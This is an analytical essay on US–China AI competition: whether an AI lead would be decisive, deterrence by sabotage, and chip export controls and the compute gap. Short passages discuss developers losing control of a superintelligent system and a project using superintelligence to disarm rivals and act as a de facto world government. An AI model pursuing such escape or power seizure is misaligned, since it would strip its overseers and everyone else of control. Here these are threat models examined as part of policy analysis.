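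The coalition against Huawei never produced a new competitor of similar size. In 2019 the White House considered financing Nokia and Ericsson, and Congress later set aside $1.5 billion for alternatives, mainly Open RAN, a set of common interfaces that lets an operator combine radios and software from different companies. Small firms can then compete to supply part of a network. But AT&T awarded the biggest American Open RAN contract, worth up to $14 billion, to Ericsson in 2023, and Nokia lost the most business as a result.

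The market has instead become more concentrated. The top five suppliers held 96 percent of it in the first nine months of 2025, up from 95 percent in 2024, according to the research firm Dell'Oro Group. An operator that can't buy from Huawei or ZTE usually has to choose between Ericsson and Nokia, with Samsung as a third option in some countries.

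## The argument that a lead in AI would be decisive, 2014 to 2026

The United States could cut Huawei off from advanced chips, but it couldn't stop much of the world from buying Huawei's radios. Many people expect a lead in AI to achieve far more, because AI can help build better AI, so a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this outcome a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The term means a lead "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Mateusz, *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). The holder could be a single project with no allies, if it developed superintelligence months before anyone else.

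The AI researcher Paul Christiano tested the idea with arithmetic in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online group that was reading the book. If a project with a budget of $1 billion became 1,000 times as productive, it would match an ordinary organisation spending $1 trillion a year, which was less than the world's military spending. Even a 10,000-fold gain would give it only about an eighth of world output at the time. Christiano thought a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but that a government would probably seize the project first if the change were slower.

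Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, predicts that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. He thinks the American-led coalition had roughly that lead over Iraq in 1991, when it lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 of Iraq's. If AI improved itself fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive.

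In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

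These proposals give allies different roles. Aschenbrenner writes of an alliance of democracies, but his argument depends little on the allies. In his plan, the United States builds the data centres at home, guards the secrets and pulls ahead. Once it is clearly winning, it offers China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on the technology. Amodei's plan requires partners much earlier, to control the supply chain, and more of them later, to isolate the countries that refuse to join.

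In Hurd's terms, both plans rely on coercion and self-interest, and neither explains why countries outside the coalition would consider its leadership rightful. Amodei came closer to addressing that question in a January 2026 essay, where he argued, according to The Decoder, that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

### Five premises and their combined probability

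The argument for a decisive lead needs five premises:

1. More compute and talent produce better AI.
2. Better AI speeds up AI research, so the lead grows.
3. Rivals can't copy or sabotage the leader's AI in time.
4. The lead turns into overwhelming military or economic power.
5. That power secures the political aim.

The table shows three hypothetical readers. Each percentage is the chance that a premise holds if the ones above it do, so multiplying a reader's five percentages gives the chance that all five premises hold.

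| Premise | Doubtful reader | Undecided reader | Confident reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs produce better AI | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 2. The lead grows | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| 3. Rivals can't copy or stop it | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| 4. Overwhelming power follows | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 5. Power secures the aim | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| **All five** | **1%** | **8%** | **49%** |

The confident reader gives every premise at least 80 percent but still puts the conclusion at about even odds. Politicians talk most about chips and talent, which are the subject of premise 1. Certainty about that premise would raise the undecided reader's estimate only from 8 to 9 percent, while certainty about premise 3 would double it to 16 percent.

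Estimating each premise separately and then multiplying can mislead, because several of the premises depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose that a sudden leap and gradual progress are equally likely, and that premises 2 to 5 have chances of 90, 80, 90 and 70 percent in a leap but 30, 20, 30 and 30 percent with gradual progress. The averages equal the undecided reader's numbers. But the chance that all five premises hold is 41 percent in a leap and about half a percent with gradual progress, which averages to 21 percent instead of 8.

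Dependence between the premises can also lower the total. The more convinced rivals are that a leap would give the leader overwhelming power, the more they will risk to prevent it. If that cut the chance that premise 3 holds, given a leap, from 80 to 20 percent, the total would fall to about 5 percent. So most of the disagreement is about how sudden the change would be and what rivals would do when they saw it coming.

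### Whether the lead grows

Compute helps because it allows bigger models and more experiments. But Aschenbrenner himself estimated that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and those can leak. He also expected electricity to limit the largest training clusters before chips did, and pointed out that China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. A country could therefore lead in chips and later fall behind in the electricity to run them.

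Recent evidence that AI speeds up AI research is strong for programming. By January 2026 AI was writing 90 percent of the code for Anthropic's products, including its models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But that figure doesn't measure how much sooner the finished models arrive.

Faster programming speeds up a research project less if the rest of the work stays slow. If programming takes half of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project runs only about 1.8 times as fast. If programming takes 90 percent of the time, the project runs about 5 times as fast. Waiting for experiments to finish also limits the speedup, though a lead in compute helps shorten the wait.

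An *intelligence explosion*, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, would need models that can replace researchers as well as programmers. *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research group Forethought, calls such an explosion "fairly likely". Mateusz is less sure, because nobody knows what conditions it needs, what its limits are, or whether it could produce a decisive lead soon enough to matter.

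Even very fast progress doesn't show that a lead is growing. Suppose the length of task AI can complete doubles every six months. A follower six months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader can. If both keep doubling at the same rate, the follower's tasks will still be half as long after two years. If the leader used its AI to cut its doubling time to four months and the follower's stayed at six, the follower's tasks would be an eighth as long after two years. But the follower can also use its AI to speed up its research.

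One version of the premise survives this objection. If everyone's progress accelerates, a follower can stay six months behind and still fall further behind in ability, because the leader achieves more in each six months than it did in the last. *My takeaways from AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) describes a transition to superintelligence that might take a single year and come from better software without new chips. Open models would then lag too far behind to check the leader. Späth found that they have so far repeatedly closed the gap within months, which suggests that the lead was not yet growing on its own.

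### Copying and sabotage

Aschenbrenner worries most that rivals will copy the leader's work. He thought security at American labs was so poor in 2024 that China could easily steal the key methods, some of which a person could explain in an hour-long phone call. A thief who took a finished model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, would not need to train one. Better security can protect weights, but it can't hide the fact that an approach works, so rivals don't always need spies. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months after seeing that OpenAI's approach worked.

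*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that better security also creates a problem. Rivals can keep pace if their spying works. If it fails and they believe the leader is about to gain total military superiority, they have a reason to attack before that happens. The leader could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could hide the whole project, or if its rivals still expected to win. Rivals who don't understand the stakes aren't racing, so there would be less need to race against them. The project would probably need too much electricity and equipment to hide. And if rivals expect to win, the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

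In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a proposal for deterrence on this danger. Hendrycks runs an AI safety nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They called it *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly degrading its training runs and go as far as bombing its data centres. The three argued that such a standoff already exists between the AI superpowers because this sabotage is relatively easy. They also wanted states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to continue competing economically and militarily.

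If they are right, premise 3 fails, and whoever leads in compute has something valuable to lose. The possibility of sabotage then makes an uncontested victory less likely, but it doesn't make anyone safe, because deterrence by sabotage is less stable than nuclear deterrence. A country retaliates with nuclear weapons after an attack that everybody can see, whereas a saboteur has to act beforehand, on a guess about what a rival's model will soon be able to do. If better software drove the leap, as Alexander describes, outsiders might notice little. Sabotage also only delays a rival, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

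### From better AI to overwhelming power

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could even defeat nuclear deterrence. Better sensors might find submarines, tiny drones might disable missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each warhead. As an example of good defences, he cites those that intercepted 99 percent of the roughly 300 drones and missiles Iran fired at Israel in 2024.

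That success rate wouldn't be nearly enough against nuclear weapons. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 300 warheads, about three would get through on average, and there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one. At 99.9 percent, the chance of at least one would still be 26 percent. This calculation treats each warhead separately, so it doesn't cover a single cyberattack that disabled the command system, which might stop all 300 together.

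In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that any rational government would attempt such a strike. Hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, and one failure could be intolerable. Weisiger also sees limits to what intelligence can do in ordinary battles. Competent opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist has to gamble. The German invasion of France in 1940 succeeded, but an earlier French and British response could have cut off the attacking army. A superior AI might find the best available gamble and still be unable to guarantee that it succeeds. It also couldn't reliably hack into a system that isn't connected to any network.

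Weisiger argues that speed would be an advantage on the battlefield, but that opponents in Ukraine have answered drones with jammers and netting. An army that depended on AI would lose equipment constantly and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced its losses. AI would widen the gap between armies that use it well and armies that don't, but two advanced armies would be more evenly matched than proponents of a decisive lead suggest.

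This makes manufacturing crucial. Colin Kahl's January 2026 essay *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that the United States could stay ahead in the best models and AI services while China took the lead in putting slightly weaker AI into robots, factories and machines. Kahl thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric" division of power between the two. A swarm of a million drones, for example, has to be both designed and manufactured, and different countries might lead in each.

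Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence would soon solve robotics as well. If the leader's economy grew by 30 percent a year and its rival's by 3 percent, the ratio between them would grow about tenfold in ten years. That lead would be overwhelming, but the rival would have most of a decade to respond. Kahl describes the current competition, and Weisiger assumes that the lessons of past wars will still apply, so neither would be a good guide if the leader pulled far ahead within months.

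### From power to the political aim

America's nuclear monopoly is probably the closest precedent for a decisive technical lead. It lasted from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, copied from an American design that spies had obtained. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States kept West Berlin by flying in supplies, but the bomb didn't get it what it wanted in Eastern Europe or on atomic energy. Believers in a decisive lead can fairly reply that the United States had only about 50 bombs by mid-1948, so its monopoly didn't give it overwhelming power.

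The nuclear case is also a weaker precedent for the planned deal than it seems. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States used its lead to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, offering peaceful nuclear technology in exchange, and calls this the only approach that has worked. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, almost two decades after the American nuclear monopoly ended, and the United States drafted it with the Soviet Union.

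More military power might not help a country impose its will if a lack of power wasn't the obstacle. Weisiger points out that the United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but still couldn't impose the governments it wanted. AI propaganda might even harden resistance, because people would come to suspect that any message favouring the occupier came from a machine. Mateusz gives the example of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, where a small group of people with Stone Age tools has met attempts at contact with violence. No industrial country has imposed its way of life on them, because doing so would be morally unacceptable and there is little to gain. The example shows that a huge technical gap doesn't produce obedience if the stronger side is unwilling to do what it would take, but it is weak evidence about cases where the stronger side badly wants something.

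One early critic of Aschenbrenner and Amodei, a student of international relations writing in 2025, objected to the goal of American dominance through AI. In the critic's view, the United States led the world after 1945 partly because it provided aid, trade and institutions that other countries valued. Even in the 1990s, at the height of its power, it couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. A government that hoarded AI and alienated its partners might be left with only threats. Relying on threats is dangerous over long periods, since even a 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe compounds to about 63 percent over a century.

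The same critic expected a bid for dominance to make rivals arm in response, and thought that describing all AI progress as a security matter was helping to create the race. Whether a lead lasted would depend on how AI improved. If there were no sharp break between very capable AI and superintelligence, a rival slightly behind could still defend itself. Wohlforth's theory suggests that rivals stop balancing against a leader once its lead is large enough, but until then they would still have the motive and the means to resist.

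Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the 2024 forecasts with later events and found the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. This fits the rest of the evidence, which supports premise 1 most strongly of the five and premise 5 least.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner total military superiority, but conclude that racing is still a mistake. They see three dangers. The first is war. The second is that the developer could lose control of a system that is, by assumption, stronger than every army. A decisive lead requires extremely rapid progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system, and a race diverts resources from that work. The third is that whoever controlled such a system could overpower the rest of their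 own country as easily as a foreign one, so "America wins" might mean that one president, company or project leader wins. Building the system quickly and in secret would also weaken the country's claim to be defending democracy.

They argue that these dangers turn the race into a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. The table shows one state's payoffs, using their numbers. (Their own table swaps the 0 and the 2, which contradicts their explanation.)

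| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). On these numbers, holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so a state needs very little trust in its rival to choose it.

But the result depends heavily on assigning 0 to being at the mercy of a superintelligent rival. That outcome is supposed to be a catastrophe, and if it is worth −50 instead, holding back is better only if *p* is above 86 percent. The belief that a lead would be decisive makes racing more dangerous, but it also makes misplaced trust far more harmful, which is why Aschenbrenner expects any treaty to collapse. To cooperate, both sides would need inspections they considered almost completely reliable. Katzke and Futerman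 think this is possible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful now that the same general-purpose models serve customers and help to write their own successors.

Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion* and calls the contest a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either one reaches the finish line. Some people who expect superintelligence to be extremely powerful have also concluded that the leader should slow down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). So a government could accept the first four premises and still have good reasons not to race.

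### If the gap were large enough

Believers in a decisive lead can reply that in every historical case raised against them, the stronger side needed people who could refuse to cooperate. The United States needed soldiers willing to serve in Vietnam, voters willing to pay for the war in Afghanistan, a Turkish parliament willing to open its border and Iraqis willing to work for a new government. A state whose machines did the fighting, policing and manufacturing would need far less consent. Mack's explanation for why big nations lose small wars would no longer apply if the big nation lost no lives and spent little money fighting them.

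The research group Forethought considers the extreme case of this argument. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build superintelligence might automate almost the whole economy, raise its own army, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. It would then be a world government in practice, and would share power only if it chose to. Forethought calls this scenario speculative but thinks nobody can rule it out, because we don't know how fast or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, or how long it would last.

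This is a serious argument, and two centuries of wars can't refute it, because none of them involved such a gap. The closest case may be the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, which commenters on KatjaGrace's post debated. One pointed out that a few hundred men had twice conquered millions of people. Others replied that diseases and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, answered that a superintelligence would find local allies too. If so, a decisive advantage might include the ability to win allies, and it would be unclear whether resources or allies had decided the outcome.

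The reply also applies only after the gap has opened. Until then, the project depends on other people, and Forethought describes how they could stop it. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government is much stronger and could take it over. A single state is harder to stop, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain until that state shared its models. A coalition that contained the whole supply chain would be the hardest to stop. If that's right, allies would matter most in the years before superintelligence, even if nobody's consent mattered afterwards.

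Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies because several governments could restrain any one that turned authoritarian. It suggests fixed, weighted votes and a temporary agreement that the members would later renegotiate, as Intelsat's members did. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, since otherwise they would have strong reasons to steal the models or attack the data centres. The United States would currently struggle without such partners, because its AI companies rely on factories in Taiwan for their best chips, and those factories rely on machines from the Netherlands.

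## Export controls and the gap in AI computing power, 2022 to 2026

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no factory that makes them. Every advanced chip it sells depends on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and several of those companies have no close competitor. Since 2022 the United States has tried to use this supply chain to keep China from training the most advanced AI models.

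| Stage | Main suppliers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google and AMD | United States |
| Lithography, which prints the circuits | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | Netherlands |
| Machines that etch, coat and inspect chips | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States and Japan |
| Silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings | Shin-Etsu, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan |
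| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mostly South Korea |

Nvidia holds 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market and TSMC makes about 90 percent of leading-edge processors, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

Washington could stop Nvidia's exports with an order to one company, but it had no equally simple way to stop China from making its own chips. Japanese firms sell close substitutes for many of the chipmaking machines that American firms build. The Dutch company ASML sells older deep ultraviolet machines, which can print fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes each layer several times. If only American companies had stopped selling, Chinese factories could have bought much of what they needed from Japan and the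 Netherlands.

The United States could reach foreign companies through its *foreign direct product rule*, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 it used a version of the rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC. Using the rule against ASML would have meant coercing the Netherlands, a NATO ally, over its most valuable company, and Dutch officials would still have had to police the exports.

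### How the controls spread to allies

The first controls, dated 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), an update to the rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The original rules banned chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which had slower links but was otherwise about as powerful as its best chip. The update closed this loophole after a year, but Chinese companies had already bought many H800s. DeepSeek later used about 2,000 of them to train the model underlying its reasoning system.

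In January 2023, Dutch and Japanese officials agreed in Washington to add controls on chipmaking machines. Japan's controls took effect in July and covered 23 types of equipment. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. The Netherlands had already kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, after American lobbying. Both governments, especially Japan's, had their own worries about China's military, but neither was eager to give up the sales. In the first half of 2024, as Chinese factories stocked up, China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales.

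That year Washington warned Japan and the Netherlands that it might apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies if they didn't tighten their controls. In December the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended American authority over foreign-made chip tools, but exempted both countries because they had comparable controls. Their cooperation was thus only partly voluntary. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the American campaign was starting to look economically motivated, which suggests he doubted its legitimacy.

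South Korea and Taiwan got no exemption. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of their ordinary memory in China using American machines, so they needed Washington's permission to keep those factories up to date. Washington gave them a one-year waiver in 2022, an open-ended one in 2023, and annual licences for 2026. The December 2024 rule also stopped them from selling high-bandwidth memory to China. TSMC also relies on American machines, and Taiwan relies on American arms. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, on its own export blacklist.

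The allies' rules are still looser than many in Washington want. In November 2026, senators were considering a proposal to make the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### The diffusion rule and the H200

In its last week, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip rules and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, about 120 countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle group, along with Israel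 and Switzerland.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, partly because it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. An older licensing requirement stayed in force. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a branch in another country.

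After meeting President Xi Jinping in late 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review in January. It capped shipments of each product to China at half the number shipped to American customers and required buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The chips had to pass through the United States, which collected a 25 percent tariff.

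This time Beijing was the main obstacle. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, arrived only in August, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of the chips the United States had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large imports. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason.

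Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than depend on better ones from Nvidia. If so, China's government accepted slower progress in AI now in exchange for more independence later. Although the United States could withhold its chips, it couldn't make China willing to depend on them.

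### Measuring the compute gap

Analysts usually express compute in *H100-equivalents*, which compare each chip with the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the measure divides a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. A million chips with half the H100's peak speed count as 500,000 H100-equivalents. Slow memory or unreliable software can keep real performance well below the peak, so the measure probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips.

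A country's share of AI computing power depends on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. IAPS reports that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in 2025 and China about 15 percent, counted by location. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter. Neither method shows who uses the chips. A Chinese company, for example, can rent an American-owned chip in Malaysia.

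Satellite photographs of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia help to check these totals. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined them for Epoch AI, a research group, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted and measured the cooling units on and around the buildings, since all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Four densely cooled buildings could support about 286 megawatts of computing equipment, though one building wasn't yet running. They then used Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month delay between sale and use, to work out which chips the buildings probably held.

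The Horinger site in China had an estimated capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparing the largest sites suggests how much compute a company can easily use for a single training run, though it doesn't measure either country's total.

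The gap in new chips is wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of the estimates. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and most of Nvidia's customers are not American AI developers, so this isn't a ratio between countries either.

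### The gap between models

The gap between the two countries' best models looks much smaller than the gap in computing power. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, despite the large American lead in total compute. That was too optimistic about China. An Epoch AI analysis in January 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The index excludes models that companies in either country have not released.

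A seven-month lag does not contradict a fivefold or tenfold gap in compute, because the lag is a length of time and the gap is a ratio. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs quadruples every year, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. These rates are close to Epoch AI's estimates of past trends. Together they make a developer's effective compute grow about elevenfold a year. If a follower's effective compute grows just as fast, its lag depends on its share of the leader's compute.

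| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Lag behind the leader |
|---|---|
| One half | 3 months |
| One fifth | 8 months |
| One tenth | 11 months |
| One fourteenth (Horinger and Colossus 2) | 13 months |

So a fivefold gap in compute would produce a lag of roughly seven months, and a lag of that length isn't evidence that compute has stopped mattering. The table also shows that if the controls worked better and China's compute grew more slowly than America's, the ratio would widen and the lag would lengthen each year. Chinese developers probably have less than a fifth of the compute of the leading American ones, so other things must be helping them keep up.

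### How Chinese developers keep up

Greater efficiency helps a follower reach the leader's old position cheaply, but it reduces the lag only if the follower improves faster than the leader. IAPS notes that DeepSeek's V3 model matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, for about a tenth of the training cost, thanks to better algorithms and better Nvidia chips. But V3 came more than a year and a half after GPT-4, and much of that saving would have been available to anyone by then. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too.

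In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which saves much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. DeepSeek showed how well this works by using answers from its own reasoning model to improve much smaller ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much any model improved. Distillation works best for catching up, since a model that learns only from another's answers will have difficulty surpassing it.

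Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and Meta later released the weights of its Llama models. Chinese companies now release the weights of many of their own models, which lets them build on one another's work. Moonshot, for example, based the architecture of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's V3. Open publication probably saves scarce compute, because fewer companies have to repeat the same failed experiments.

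The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, though only some of those chips may have reached China.

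Chinese companies could legally rent computing power over the internet instead of smuggling chips, because the controls applied to shipping a chip and not to using it remotely. In May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* noted that no caps applied to such rentals, even of Nvidia's best chips, and that nobody outside the cloud companies knew how much China was renting. An October estimate put the capacity that China rents abroad at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, with a possible rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post.

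If that estimate is even roughly right, China rents more compute abroad than Huawei will make in all of 2026. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, thinks this training may have taken place in data centres outside China. Renting is therefore probably the most important of these channels for the newest models, though the effect of distillation is harder to express as a number of months.

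On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule requiring overseas data centres to identify the users behind Chinese and other restricted customers. The rule aims to keep those customers from training advanced models on American chips. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need new licences, because the department sees a higher risk of diversion there. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. That suggests large Chinese demand behind foreign orders, although some of the loss could come from buyers who want to avoid the paperwork.

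The rule can succeed only if companies and officials in those countries help. Commerce Department agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singapore's police, and the Singapore government has itself investigated the company for false declarations about servers. None of the five countries has a strong reason to give up Chinese customers for the sake of an American lead in AI. But they want American chips, so they more likely comply out of what Hurd calls self-interest.

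### Huawei's progress and its limits

Chinese chips have improved enough to win much of the home market. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 86 percent more than a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent to 678,000. These figures come from *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a summary by the investment firm AdValorem of data from the research company IDC. Huawei also sells systems that link 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, to make up for the weakness of each chip. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's newest chip may equal Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar, which matters for running models.

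Training AI models on Chinese chips is harder. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI blamed unreliable and poorly documented software, and expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips whenever they could get them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its service on Western hardware.

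Chinese companies have since made bolder claims. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* investigated whether that is plausible. The AI developer Z.ai has reportedly built a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips (James 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). The site's power capacity would be more than three times Horinger's. But only part of it was running in July, and Z.ai's known clusters had about 10,000 chips each.

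Huawei can't yet make enough AI chips to meet Chinese demand, so in September it shelved plans to sell them abroad, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. It is therefore far from repeating its success in 5G, where it had plenty of equipment to offer countries that ignored American warnings.

Epoch AI's explanation of the shortage suggests that allies matter, because the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix and processors from TSMC. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

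Losing access to TSMC has also weakened Huawei's chips. The 910C delivers about 0.76 H100-equivalents. Its successor, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC, and at a common level of precision it performs about half as many operations per second as an H100. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the processor smaller because too many large ones from SMIC would have been defective. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC will probably stay at a density equivalent to 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade, while TSMC moves well beyond it. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but not in its AI chips before 2030.

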